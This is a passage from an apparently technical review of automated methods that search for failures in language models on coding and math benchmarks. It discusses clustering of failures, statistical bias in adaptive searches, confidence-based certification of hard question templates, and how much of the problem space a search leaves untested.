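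ProbeLLM compares its method with its own versions of AutoDetect and PAIR, and presents the comparison only as a reference point. Its version of AutoDetect starts from sampled benchmark questions instead of an examiner's list and stops after at most three rounds. ProbeLLM's method has the advantage of starting from known failures.

Even a fair comparison of failure rates would not show which method better describes a model's weaknesses. A search could reach 90 failures in 100 questions by writing variations on a single slicing mistake, but a developer would learn more from 50 failures of ten different kinds. A high failure rate can also be due to the model that wrote the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 20% of the MBPP-based questions when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 71% when Llama 3.3 70B did. A search that finds almost nothing but failures also has few successes to compare them with.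 At a failure rate of 90%, ProbeLLM's 100 questions on MBPP include about ten successes.

Huang and colleagues also counted clusters across all five of their benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B's failures on the original benchmarks formed four clusters averaging 60 failures each. Its failures on ProbeLLM's questions formed 19 clusters averaging 13, so both sets had about 240 clustered failures. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number of clusters rose from two to eleven.

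Smaller clusters can have more precise names, but 19 clusters are not necessarily 19 weaknesses. The broad mode changes the topic, and the text of the question still influences the clustering, so one kind of mistake on two topics may form two clusters. The clusters also depend on the clustering settings. When Huang and colleagues varied these settings, pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting did so under 55% to 82% of the settings on average, depending on the model.

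The noise rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 37.0% with ProbeLLM, 60.9% with AutoDetect and 77.2% with PAIR. ProbeLLM's rate is lower partly because its local mode writes close variants of failed questions, which naturally cluster together. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the target, half of the failures ProbeLLM found were noise. Some of these may be real weaknesses that the search found only once.

Five computer science students checked samples of ProbeLLM's output. They judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct. When shown four failures from one cluster and one from another, they picked out the odd one 93% of the time. They gave the descriptions average ratings between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness. These results are good evidence that the clusters are coherent, though the students may sometimes have spotted the odd one by its topic alone.

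The students also agreed with GPT-5.2's grading in every case they checked. This matters because in the main experiments GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, described the errors and graded the answers. It graded by comparing each answer with the reference, so for a coding task it had to recognize a correct program that took a different approach. Unit tests would not depend on this judgment. Language-model judges can be very wrong in other settings. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) tested one class of attacks on AI agents and found a gap of 73 to 100 percentage points between the success rates a judge reported and those measured by running the attacks.

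### Whether the names predict new failures

A good name should help predict which problems a model will fail before anyone has seen its answers. Zeng and colleagues tested this for code on DS-1000, a benchmark of Python data-science problems. They used 600 problems to build the tree and find weak nodes, then placed the 400 held-out problems in the tree according to the capabilities they required. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B generally scored below the threshold on held-out problems in weak nodes, and their accuracy tended to fall further when the threshold was stricter. This is an easier test than one with newly written problems, because the held-out problems came from the same benchmark.

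Some of the named weaknesses were more accurate than others. Llama 3.1 8B solved 48.7% of the held-out MATH problems overall. Among the weaknesses that EvalTree named, Llama solved 16.7% of the problems on polynomial equations and their complex roots, but 46.5% of those on numeral systems, which is only slightly below its overall accuracy. TextDiff's list included matrices and determinants, where Llama solved 60.0%. *TIDE* (2026), which compares its own method with EvalTree and three others, also uses accuracy on held-out problems as a check.

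Fu, Heddaya and Tan (2026), in *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis*, named a model's weaknesses and then wrote new problems to match each one. They gave Llama 3.3 70B five attempts at each MATH problem and kept the problems it failed every time. They then used a tool called Hypogenic, which prompts a language model to propose hypotheses about these failures, for example that Llama struggles with modular arithmetic, divisibility and other properties of whole numbers. The tool scores each hypothesis by how well it fits the data. They repeated this with five lists of mathematical skills, from broad to detailed, and took the two best hypotheses from each.

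Llama wrote new problems for each of the ten hypotheses. Fu and colleagues removed flawed problems, obtained answers from three stronger models and checked them by hand. They then tested Llama on 20 problems per hypothesis. It solved 45% of the problems on modular arithmetic and divisibility, compared with 77% of the MATH benchmark. On three other hypotheses it solved between 55% and 70%. On the remaining six it solved 90% or 95%, so it scored higher on more than half of the proposed weaknesses than on the benchmark.

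These results are rough, because one problem changes a solve rate by five points. The 77% is also an imperfect baseline, since Llama may write easier problems than those in MATH whatever the topic. Problems that Llama wrote without any hypothesis would be a better baseline. Still, one hypothesis about evaluating and composing functions gave a solve rate of 90%, while another about evaluating and transforming functions gave 55%. If such similar names lead to such different results, a name alone does little to predict which problems the model will fail.

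The scoring may explain why some of the hypotheses were wrong. Fu and colleagues describe running Hypogenic on the dataset of failed problems. If that dataset contained few solved problems, a broad hypothesis would fit it well whether or not it described a weakness. For example, one of the ten hypotheses was that Llama fails on problems that involve adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing whole numbers. Nearly all mathematics problems involve these operations, and Llama solved 95% of the new problems. Blaming arithmetic for the failures is the same mistake as blaming lists when the solved problems use them just as often.

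A hypothesis can also predict failures correctly but be wrong about their cause. Fu and colleagues point out that Llama might fail a modular arithmetic problem because of the problem's wording, the length of the reasoning or some other skill the problem requires. An evaluator could check whether the wording is responsible by rewording the problem while keeping the mathematics the same. For coding, they could use DyCodeEval's rewritten problems.

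ProbeLLM's local mode tests a suspected weakness on new questions, but it does this before the program names any weaknesses. Huang and colleagues do not report a further test with questions written from the finished descriptions. Prism's third phase generates five new problems for each weak node, but the weaknesses' names are only combinations of preset concepts and a difficulty level.

Saban groups problems by which models fail them, which avoids relying on names. The groups came from six benchmarks, including HumanEval and MBPP, and 18 models. To predict whether a new model would fail at least half the problems in a group, Saban used the results of the most similar known model. The predictions had an AUC of 0.88, meaning that a group the model did fail ranked above one it did not 88% of the time. A majority vote of the known models gave an AUC of 0.74. There is less evidence on code because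 12 of the 18 models had no results on HumanEval or MBPP.

Many of these groups are hard to name. Some combine general-knowledge questions with Python tasks because the same models fail both. GPT-5.4 labeled each group from five examples, but the predictions use the pass-and-fail pattern, so different labels would not change their accuracy.

### Whether training on them helps

If a named weakness is real, training on problems that target it should help more than training on general ones. Zeng and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, using five weaknesses that EvalTree had identified from its results on DS-1000. GPT-4o mini wrote 128 problems targeting these weaknesses, along with solutions. Training on them raised the model's accuracy on the held-out problems from 29.2% to 36.9%. This was a larger gain than training on the same number of problems written for Python data science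 in general, or for the weaknesses identified by TextDiff or QualEval.

This is evidence that EvalTree's weak nodes are useful, but not necessarily that their names are. Each time GPT-4o mini wrote a new problem, it was also given five example problems from the node, and these may account for most of the gain. The clustering method used to build the tree also affected the result. With a different method, accuracy after training reached only 33.4%, about half the gain. On MATH, the two methods gave nearly the same result.

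AutoDetect provides the clearest evidence that failure rate and usefulness are different. Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on problems from four methods and tested it on HumanEval. Besides AutoDetect and PAIR, they used Self-Instruct, which generates varied problems without looking for failures, and OPRO, in which a language model repeatedly improves its proposals using the scores of earlier ones.

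| Source of training problems | Failure rate on those problems | HumanEval score after training |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 13.4% |
| Self-Instruct | 38.7% | 14.6% |
| OPRO | 95.1% | 14.0% |
| PAIR | 83.3% | 15.2% |
| AutoDetect | 92.4% | 18.7% |

OPRO had the highest failure rate but the smallest gain, one extra problem out of 164. Cheng and colleagues explain that OPRO and PAIR kept exploiting the same weaknesses, whereas AutoDetect's problems were more varied. AutoDetect beat PAIR by only about six problems, but it also came first on the mathematics and instruction-following tests. Llama 2 7B gained more from problems AutoDetect found by testing it than from problems found by testing GPT-3.5, which suggests that targeting the model's own weaknesses helped.

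Huang and colleagues trained models on a mixture of questions the models had answered incorrectly and correctly. Performance on other difficult ProbeLLM questions improved most with 150 to 200 training examples and fell slightly with more, while scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed about the same. However, they trained the models on the questions, not on the descriptions of failure modes, and did not compare the results with training on an equal number of ordinary questions. The experiment therefore does not show whether sorting the failures into 19 named clusters was more useful for training than the original list.

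## How to tell a real weakness from a chance failure

A model that solves most problems of a certain kind will still fail some of them. If a search covers hundreds of kinds, the model will fail every tested problem of a few kinds by chance, and these will look like real weaknesses until someone tests them again.

### Why the worst results exaggerate

Suppose a tree has 200 nodes and the target model fails 30% of the problems at every one, so no node is weaker than any other. The search tests the model on three problems from each node. The chance that the model fails all three at a node is 0.3³, or 2.7%, so about five of the 200 nodes will have an observed failure rate of 100%. An evaluator will list these five as the model's worst areas, but the model will fail only about 30% of new problems from them.

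Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An extreme result usually combines a real difference with luck, and the luck does not carry over to new problems. How far the failure rate drops depends on how many real weaknesses there are. Suppose instead that the model fails 80% of the problems at 20 of the nodes and 30% at the other 180. It will then fail all three problems at about ten weak nodes and five ordinary ones. On new problems, its failure rate across these 15 nodes will be about 64%.

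More attempts reduce the exaggeration but don't remove it. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, describe drawing one number from each of several identical bell-shaped distributions and keeping the largest. On average, the largest is above the true mean, and the gap grows with the number of distributions. If the search tried each of the 200 identical nodes 20 times, the worst node would typically have about 12 failures, or 60%, which is twice the true rate.

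Some of Prism's published results rest on much less evidence. For Llama 3.1 8B, Majdinasab and colleagues list four pairs of concepts with a success rate of 0% and an average of one visit per run, which means at most three attempts over the three runs. A model that solves about 15% of problems, as this one did, will fail three in a row 61% of the time. Dynamic programming combined with functions also has a success rate of 0%, with six visits per run. Eighteen failures in a row would happen by chance only about 5% of the time, but one such result among 45 pairs is not very surprising.

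### What stronger evidence costs

To show that a model is really weak at a node, an evaluator can try to rule out a true failure rate of 50% or less. A model with a 50% failure rate would fail four problems in a row 6.3% of the time and five in a row 3.1% of the time. For a single node, an evaluator therefore needs five straight failures to meet the usual 5% significance level.

Five straight failures at a node are not enough to show a weakness when the evaluator tests 200 nodes. If the model had a 50% chance of failing each problem, it would still fail five in a row at about six of the nodes. The simplest remedy for this problem of multiple comparisons is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of nodes, giving 0.025% for each. The evaluator then needs twelve failures in a row at a node, because 0.5¹² is just under 0.025%.

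A rule that requires twelve straight failures also misses most real weaknesses. A node where the model fails 80% of the problems would meet it only 7% of the time. The evaluator can allow some successes, but this takes more problems. A rule that requires at least 38 failures in 50 problems per node is still strict enough for 200 nodes and finds 81% of the nodes with a true failure rate of 80%, but it takes 10,000 evaluations.

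Testing in two stages would cut the number of evaluations from 10,000 to about 1,050 in the example with 20 weak nodes. The evaluator could give the model three problems at each of the 200 nodes, keep the 15 or so nodes where it failed all three, and give it 30 new problems at each of those. The correction then has to cover only 15 nodes, so 23 failures out of 30 are enough. The drawback is that about half of the weak nodes never reach the second stage, because the model passes at least one of the first three problems there.

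The second stage must leave out each node's first three results. The evaluator kept a node because the model failed those three problems, so counting those results would add three guaranteed failures to its total.

All these calculations assume the evaluator fixes the number of problems in advance. A search that keeps testing a node until it has enough failures will find them at almost any node. At a node with a true failure rate of 50%, it takes 62 problems on average to get five failures in a row.

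### How the search biases its own averages

A search also introduces a bias when it uses earlier results to decide what to test next. Researchers first studied this in searches for the best option, such as a clinical trial that assigns more patients to the treatments that are doing well. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that the average result for each option then tends to be too low. The search runs more tests on options that do well early by luck, which brings their averages back toward the truth, but it runs fewer on options that do badly by luck, so their averages stay too low.

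The proof requires two conditions. A higher average for an option must never make the algorithm less likely to choose it, and when the algorithm passes over an option, that option's results must not affect which of the others it picks. Nie and colleagues show that several standard algorithms meet both conditions, including the ε-greedy kind that Prism uses.

Their smallest example also applies to a search that rewards failure. Suppose the model fails half of the problems at each of two nodes, A and B. The program tests the model on one problem from each node, then on a third from whichever node has the higher observed failure rate, or from A if they are tied.

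If the model fails its first problem at A, A always gets the third problem, and A's recorded failure rate falls from 100% to an average of 75%. If the model passes its first problem at A, A gets the third problem only half the time, and A's recorded failure rate rises from 0% to an average of 12.5%. These two cases are equally likely, so A's average recorded failure rate is 43.75%, although its true rate is 50%. The average for B is also 43.75%.

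The same reasoning applies to Prism's second phase, which rewards failure. If the model happens to pass its first problems at a weak node, the search moves to other nodes, and the weak node continues to look easy. The first phase rewards success, so unlucky failures go uncorrected and the recorded failure rates tend to be too high. The success rates that Majdinasab and colleagues publish combine all phases, so these errors partly cancel, by an unknown amount. Both errors would be small if the code follows the printed selection formula, because that formula barely responds to the node values.

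An exploration bonus reduces bias mostly for the best option. In simulations with an upper-confidence-bound algorithm, Nie and colleagues found that the best option's estimate soon lost its bias because the algorithm kept testing that option. Estimates for the other options could stay biased even after hundreds of rounds. In a search for failures, the best option is the weakest node, so the search would estimate that node's failure rate accurately but could continue to underestimate the rates of moderately weak nodes.

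Shin and colleagues point out that this result covers only an option picked in advance, after a fixed number of rounds. Evaluators usually report the nodes with the most striking results, and they may stop when the results look clear. Both practices push the recorded failure rate up. For example, suppose the program tests a node until the model first fails, and the true failure rate p is 30%. A failure on the first problem gives a recorded rate of 100%, a failure on the second gives 50%, and so on. The average recorded rate is

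p · ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

which is about 52% when p is 30%.

The overall bias can therefore go either way. Shin and colleagues proved that it is always upward for one algorithm, lil'UCB, which tests options until one has taken up most of the tests and then reports that option and its average. In their simulations, the bias was larger when the best option was further ahead, because the algorithm stopped sooner and had fewer results to average. A search for failures that worked this way would find an obvious weakness quickly but overstate its size.

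New problems avoid these biases if the evaluator decides in advance how many to use and reports only the results on those problems. Nie and colleagues also propose a statistical correction for data that an evaluator cannot collect again.

### Certifying that a kind of question is hard

*QuickScope* (Lundy, Raman and Leyton-Brown, 2026) describes a search that keeps a confidence interval for every kind of question it tests. It works on benchmarks made of templates, which are similar to Prism's nodes. Each template specifies a kind of question, such as an arithmetic problem with a certain number of steps, and a program fills in new numbers or names each time. In the main experiments, the search looked for the templates with the highest error rates.

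The search starts with 50 random templates and proceeds in batches of 20 questions. Half of each batch goes to the template with the highest observed error rate, and the other half goes to templates with the highest upper confidence bounds. From time to time the program adds new templates, choosing about half of them at random and the rest with a statistical model trained on the results so far.

The intervals have to remain valid even though the program checks them repeatedly and for many templates at once. For each template, it therefore allows an error probability of only

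0.01 / (26.71 · n² · m²)

where n is the number of templates in play and m is the number of questions it has tried from this one. The allowance shrinks as either number grows, so neither adding templates nor waiting for a lucky run makes a false finding likely.

This protection requires many more questions. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that the error rate on a template is at least 90%. For one template, with the number of questions fixed in advance, 29 wrong answers in a row are enough at the 5% level. With 50 templates and the error probability above, an exact binomial bound would require about 250.

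Once the lower end of a template's interval reaches a set threshold, the program certifies the template as hard and stops testing it. This keeps the search from using its whole budget on templates already known to be hard. In the main experiments, the threshold was 90% on two benchmarks and 70% on the third, which uses multiple-choice questions with four options, so random guessing gives an error rate of 75%.

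In another version, adaptive certification, the program keeps testing certified templates and raises the threshold as more are certified. This suits an evaluator who has only a rough idea of how hard a template should be.

Lundy and colleagues ran their main tests on GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, with reasoning turned off. Each run used 20,000 model calls. In a second set of runs with the same number of calls, they spread the questions evenly over the templates. The three benchmarks, none of which involves writing code, were DyVal (arithmetic, equations and logic), Grid Reasoning (shortest paths and largest islands on a grid) and STEER-ME (microeconomics).

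They then tested each method's top templates again, until each had at least 200 results. On DyVal and Grid Reasoning, the ten templates that QuickScope ranked highest had an average error rate above 99%, while those from uniform sampling averaged below 98%. Even the worst of QuickScope's top templates tended to have an error rate at least as high as the uniform sampling average.

The gap is small because these benchmarks contain many templates that the model nearly always gets wrong, so even a single wrong answer is a fairly good clue. The results for GPT-5 mini, from a slightly older version of QuickScope, show a larger advantage on one benchmark and none on another:

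| Benchmark | Average error rate, QuickScope's top ten | Average error rate, uniform sampling's top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Grid Reasoning | about 99% | 95.1% |
| DyVal | 98.4% to 100%, depending on the version | 97.1% |
| STEER-ME | 88% to 90% | 88% to 90% |

The retest may also favor QuickScope somewhat. The paper does not say whether the 200 results per template include results from the original search. If they do, almost all of the results for a uniformly sampled DyVal template would still be new, because 20,000 questions over 4,440 templates is fewer than five each. QuickScope's top templates received many more questions in the search, so a much larger share of their 200 results could be old. Reporting results only for new questions would remove this possible bias.

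On DyVal and Grid Reasoning, the retested error rate fell inside the original interval for all of the top 100 templates. Certification shifted effort from the top-ranked templates to lower-ranked ones, as intended. On Grid Reasoning, it made the intervals for the top ten templates 8.1% wider on average and those for the next 90 templates 20.0% narrower.

The results were noisier on STEER-ME. With an error rate of p, the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is p(1 − p), which is 0.19 at 75% but only 0.01 at 99%. Measuring a 75% error rate therefore takes about twenty times as many questions as measuring a 99% error rate to the same precision. This matters for coding problems because a strong model might fail only half or three quarters of the problems in a weak area.

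Lundy and colleagues also count timeouts and unreadable answers as correct, so that the search does not target problems that cause them. On Grid Reasoning, 5.2% of GPT-5.4 nano's answers were unreadable. Prism, by contrast, counts Llama 3.1 405B's formatting errors as failures.

A confidence interval estimates how often the model's answers are graded as wrong, whether or not the grading is correct. For the templates in these benchmarks, a program can compute the correct answers, but a coding search that relied on faulty tests would count the tests' errors as weaknesses in the model.

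### How Prism's safeguards compare

Majdinasab and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers vary and that detailed results may differ between runs. They could have reduced this variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. They chose not to, because studies had found that models explore fewer solutions at low temperatures, which could make them look less capable. Even a temperature of zero would not have removed chance, because each visit to a node produces a different problem.

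Repeating the whole search three times is the main protection against chance in the published averages. This makes the averages steadier but does not correct a bias that all three runs share. If each search tends to abandon nodes after a lucky pass, the average of three searches is still too optimistic.

The three runs would be more useful for checking individual nodes. In the earlier example of 200 nodes with a true failure rate of 30% and three attempts each, the model will fail every attempt at about five nodes in a single run. If an evaluator counted a node as weak only when this happened in at least two of three independent runs, the expected number of false weaknesses would fall to about 0.4. The preprint gives averages over the runs, which don't show whether a weakness appeared in all three or only one. Each run also grows its own tree, so some nodes may be missing from one or two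 runs.

Prism's random choices let the search return to nodes it would otherwise ignore, which limits how long an unlucky result can go uncorrected. But Nie and colleagues showed that making some choices at random does not remove the bias as long as the other choices still depend on the results.

The third phase comes closest to a proper retest because it tests five variations on each weak node. Five failures out of five would be enough to reject a true failure rate of 50% for a single node, but not for every node in a long list. Fewer failures would leave a lot of doubt. With four, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 28% to over 99%.

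Even so, a node with a true failure rate of 30% will fail all five variations only about once in 400 times, so the third phase should expose most of the nodes that the search picked because of chance failures. But Majdinasab and colleagues average their success rates by concept and difficulty over the whole tree, which combines the new results with those that led the search to pick the nodes. They could report the third phase separately without running any new tests.

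At an average of six model calls per node, a Prism tree with 200 nodes uses about 1,200 calls. With QuickScope's budget of 20,000 calls, and at least three calls per evaluation, Prism could run at most about 6,700 evaluations, or about 33 per node.

### Why the overall pass rate does not measure ability

Even if every node's pass rate were accurate, the pass rate over the whole tree would still depend on where the search went, as in the earlier example with sorting and concurrency problems.

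In the 2026 version, Majdinasab and colleagues argue that Prism reduces this kind of bias because every model has the same set of possible nodes. They object that in other adaptive methods, a chance failure can send two models down different paths and so give them different tasks. But this can happen in Prism too, because a model's results affect which nodes the program visits and how often.

Reweighting can sometimes correct the overall score. Suppose the search in the sorting and concurrency example used 100 problems, and the model solved 18 of the 20 on sorting and 40 of the 80 on concurrency, or 58% overall. If the evaluator wants an equal mix, the score is the average of the two pass rates, (90% + 50%)/2 = 70%. This score is almost as precise as one from 50 problems of each kind. Its standard error, a measure of how much the score would vary by chance, is 4.4 points instead of 4.1.

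This works only if the search has tested every kind of problem in the mix often enough. With two sorting problems and 98 on concurrency, the standard error would be about 11 points. If the search had tested no sorting problems, weighting could not recover the model's score on sorting. Prism often leaves such gaps because it never creates the nodes beyond a branch that stops growing.

Reweighting also requires a reliable pass rate for each kind of problem. If the program stopped testing sorting because of an early run of passes, reweighting would carry that lucky result into the overall score.

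Another approach is to record how likely the program was to choose each node and divide each result by that probability, so that results from rarely chosen nodes count for more. This can correct for the search's bias if every node in the mix always has some chance of selection. A search that strictly follows the highest upper confidence bound gives all other nodes no chance at a given step. Prism makes some choices at random, which gives those nodes a small chance, but that chance shrinks quickly with depth. With four children per node and ε = 0.2, the program takes a particular non-preferred child 5% of the time. It reaches a node that requires four such choices in a row with a probability of one in 160,000, so a single result from that node would outweigh all the others.

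The evaluator also has to decide what mix of problems "overall ability" refers to. About two thirds of Prism's 5,115 possible nodes combine four, five or six concepts, so weighting all nodes equally would give those combinations about two thirds of the total weight. A company choosing a coding assistant would probably want weights that reflect the work its programmers do.

A simpler approach is to measure overall ability separately, before the search begins, on problems drawn at random from a chosen mix. With 200 problems, the margin of error is at most seven percentage points, and the same results can determine where the search starts.

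## How much of the problem space the tree leaves untested

A search can measure the failure rate accurately at every node it visits and still miss a serious weakness at a node it never reaches. This risk depends on coverage, the share of a defined problem space that an evaluation has tested.

### Counting the nodes

Prism has 5,115 possible nodes, one for each of 1,023 (2¹⁰ − 1) sets of concepts at each of five difficulty levels. In the first phase, GPT-4o's tree had 150 nodes, which is at most 2.9% of this space, and Llama 3.1 8B's had 50, at most 1%. The second phase can add new combinations, but the third only varies existing ones.

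The 2.9% figure overstates the gap because many nodes cover similar problems. Nearly every sorting program contains a loop, a conditional and a function, so one problem could often test both the node for sorting alone and the node for all four concepts. A more realistic goal is to test every pair of concepts at every difficulty level. Ten concepts form 45 pairs, which makes 225 cells across five difficulty levels.

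A tree of 150 nodes can cover all 225 combinations of a concept pair and a level, since a node with four concepts contains six pairs. For example, an evaluator could divide the ten concepts into five groups of two and combine each group with every other group. This gives ten sets of four concepts, and every pair of concepts appears in at least one set. Testing each set at all five levels would take 50 nodes.

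### What pairwise coverage guarantees

Software testers use the same idea to check programs with too many combinations of settings to try them all. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines coverage as the proportion of valid combinations of two, three or more values that appear in a test set. If a program crashes whenever two particular settings occur together, a test set that covers all pairs will trigger the crash.

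Testing a language model gives no such certainty, because the model may fail only some of the problems that combine two concepts. If it fails 30% of them, a single problem has a 30% chance of revealing the weakness. Nine problems raise the chance to 96%, but testing nine at each of the 50 nodes would take 450 evaluations.

Covering all pairs also leaves larger combinations untested. *A Review of Pair-wise Testing* (2016) cites a finding by NIST, the US standards institute, that all failures can be triggered by interactions of at most four to six settings. Covering every set of three concepts would mean filling 600 cells, and covering every set of four would mean filling 1,050. But NIST's finding is about ordinary software, where a setting either has a certain value or does not. Concept labels are vaguer, so the same limit may not hold for them.

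The 50-node design also can't separate the effects of the two concepts in each group, because they always appear together. Testers avoid this by treating each concept as present or absent and requiring cases where one appears without the other. A second set of 50 nodes, with the concepts grouped differently, would supply those cases.

### Branches that close early

A first-phase node can branch only if its value is at least 0.4, so early failures can leave whole regions untested. Suppose the model solves 70% of recursion problems at every level, each node gets one evaluation, and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. To move from very easy to very hard recursion one level at a time, the search needs the model to pass four problems in a row, which happens 24% of the time. In the other 76% of searches, this branch stops before it reaches very hard problems, even though the model solves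 those as often as easier ones.

Failures near the root can leave the most nodes untested. Recursion is in 512 of the 1,023 sets, so about half of all possible nodes include it. If the only starting node for recursion closes, the search can reach those nodes only by returning to that starting node later or by choosing it as the partner when expanding another node. Majdinasab and colleagues do not specify whether a merge partner must also be above the threshold.

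A model that fails at one level will usually fail at the next, but Llama 3.1 405B's results on medium and hard problems suggest that this isn't always true. One safeguard would be to set aside a small number of evaluations for nodes drawn at random from the whole space, whether or not the tree has reached them. If the model were weak at 10% of all nodes, 30 random draws would include at least one weak node 96% of the time. A single problem at a weak node might not expose the weakness, but the draws would still give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate across the space.

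### An untested cell is not a strength

A combination of concepts can be missing from a list of weaknesses because the model handles it well or because the search never tried it. A reader who assumes the model handles every missing combination well will overrate the model.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Functions with sorting, the untested pair that the preprint lists at 0% for Llama 3.1 8B, is one of three such cases among the 24 pairs with that score. The same printed number covers very different amounts of evidence:

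| Pair of concepts | Published success rate | Visits per run | True success rates that fit the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionals and error handling | 0% | 0 | 0% to 100% |
| Algorithms and dynamic programming | 0% | 1 | 0% to 63% |
| Functions and dynamic programming | 0% | 6 | 0% to 15% |

(The last column uses a one-sided 95% limit and assumes that all three runs had the listed number of visits.)

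The published score of 0% for Llama 3.1 8B on very hard problems may have the same flaw. The search for this model stayed mostly at the easy level, so the score may be based on few or no very hard problems.

A published result should mark each untested cell "not tested" instead of giving it a number, and report the number of problems and a confidence interval for every other cell. It should also include the results that led the search to close each branch, so readers can tell whether the search stopped testing that region after one failure or ten.

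### Many copies of one weakness

A search can also leave gaps because it finds a kind of problem the model often fails and keeps returning to it. In QuickScope's tests of GPT-5.4 nano on DyVal, the five highest-ranked templates from each of three versions of the search were almost identical. All 15 were arithmetic problems with nine or ten layers of steps and two inputs to each step. They differed only in details such as the order of the description.

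Lundy and colleagues tried to spread the search out by penalizing templates similar to those it had already certified as hard. They measured similarity with a random forest, the same statistical model that proposes new templates. Each of its many decision trees sorts the templates into small groups. The similarity of two templates is the share of trees that put them in the same group, so the attributes that best predict errors count the most.

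At a certification threshold of 80%, the ordinary search certified 81 DyVal templates, all arithmetic. The search with the penalty certified only 46, but six of these were systems of linear equations, a second type of task. On Grid Reasoning, the penalty reduced the number from 87 to 51, and the certified templates covered a wider range of island sizes, island counts and blocked paths.

Losing 35 certified templates matters little if they were near-copies of the others. A developer would learn more from six templates of a new type than from another 35 on deep arithmetic. But three of DyVal's five task types produced no certified templates in either search. The number of certified templates alone doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 nano is better at those tasks or the search tested them too little to certify any.

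ProbeLLM's broad mode serves the same goal by requesting questions on new topics. Prism could use a similar penalty to lower the score of any node that shares most of its concepts with nodes already confirmed as weak.

### Hard problems and surprising failures

What a search finds also depends on what it counts as a weakness. Lundy and colleagues ran a second experiment on DyVal in which they divided a template's error rate by a measure of its complexity:

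error rate / log₂(cᵈ)

Here d is the number of layers and c is the number of inputs to each step. With two inputs per step, the divisor is the number of layers, so a model that fails every two-layer problem scores 0.5, and one that fails every ten-layer problem scores 0.1.

Only six templates appeared in the top 100 of both searches. In the list based on raw error, 76% of templates had seven to ten layers, while 89% in the complexity-weighted list had two or three. The top ten templates in the weighted list had an average error rate of 91.1% and scored 0.46 on the weighted scale, compared with 99.4% and 0.11 for the top ten in the raw-error list.

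The formula causes part of this difference. With two inputs per step, a ten-layer template can score at most 0.1, while a two-layer template scores higher than that once its error rate passes 20%. More interestingly, GPT-5.4 nano failed about nine in ten of the problems from some very simple templates. A search for the highest raw error was unlikely to report these templates because it had found deep ones with error rates close to 100%.

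Prism's second-phase reward does not depend on difficulty, so failing a very easy problem earns no more than failing a very hard one. Weighting the reward by difficulty would direct the search toward surprising failures, which users may care about most. In Prism, however, a failure on a very easy problem is especially likely to come from a faulty test.

### Methods that aim for variety

Some methods make variety a goal from the start. *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early example for code, ACES, which writes Python puzzles. Each puzzle is a function that checks a proposed answer and returns "True" if it is correct. In one puzzle from the collection that ACES started with, the answer is the digits of 8⁸⁸ in strings of length eight.

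ACES keeps an archive of puzzles, divided into 21,700 cells. Each cell stands for a combination of skills from a list of 20, such as recursion or hashing. In each round, the program picks a cell at random, finds the three nearest cells that already contain puzzles, and takes one puzzle from each, favoring difficult ones. A language model uses these examples to write five new puzzles for the chosen cell. A solver tries each new puzzle 50 times. The program discards any puzzle the solver never solves and rates the difficulty of the rest by how often the solver failed. In the 2024 version, Llama 3 70B did all the writing, solving and labeling.

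After 6,400 attempts to write a puzzle, ACES had filled up to 700 cells, far more than methods that changed existing puzzles without aiming for a particular cell. That is only 3.2% of the cells, about the same share as GPT-4o's tree reached in Prism. The puzzles were also hard for other models, with an average pass@1 of 19% across 11 models, compared with 60% on existing benchmark problems.

The count of 700 depends on the labels, which are not very accurate. When Pourcel and colleagues labeled 60 puzzles by hand, they found that 71% of the skills the model had assigned were correct and that it had found 75% of the skills it should have. If errors are independent, a puzzle with three labels has only a 36% chance that all three are right. The researchers therefore also measured how far apart the puzzles were according to embedding models not used in the search, and ACES still scored highest.

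In early trials, when the model that wrote the puzzles was asked for a rare combination of skills, it wrote a simple puzzle and listed the skills in the description, and the labeler then assigned those skills to the puzzle. Pourcel and colleagues reduced this problem by generating the description separately, without mentioning the requested skills. Prism can make the same error because it labels each problem with the concepts it requested, whether or not the problem needs them. A second model could label the finished problems without being given the request.

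More recent methods use related ideas, mostly to produce training data. *DéjàQ* (2026) also divides its problems into cells, and a new problem replaces the old one in its cell only if it scores higher. *Formal Disco* (2026) generates programs with proofs of correctness and is designed to spread them evenly over four features, including method size and loop structure. It measures this spread by entropy, which is highest when every value of a feature is equally common and which tended to rise from one iteration to the next. This shows variety only in the features the system was designed to vary. One of the methods that Pourcel and colleagues compared with ACES did well when measured with the embedding model it was optimizing for, but the advantage did not carry over to other measures.

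*InfoSynth* (2026), a method for making coding benchmarks, creates an easier, an equally difficult and a harder version of each problem. In Prism, an easier version would let the search go back and test a level it had skipped.

### The same problem in new words

Even a cell with many problems may contain little variety. Language models repeat themselves when they write problems in separate calls, because they have no record of what they wrote before. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model wrote 200 batches of five exam questions, starting afresh each time. In the last 50 batches, 34% of the questions were near-duplicates of questions from the first 50 batches.

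Coding problems show the same tendency. Nvidia's developers got many duplicates when they generated training data for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) with prompts as simple as "Write a Python function", sometimes with a difficulty level. Prism's prompts are more specific because they name the concepts. But in the preprint's algorithm, the problem writer receives only those concepts and the difficulty level, and the number of obvious, very easy problems about conditionals and functions is limited.

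Repetition especially weakens the third phase, which relies on five different problems per node. If the results on any two problems have a correlation of 0.5, the five give about as much information as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1.7 independent problems. If all five are really the same problem, five failures are evidence of one difficult problem rather than a difficult kind of problem.

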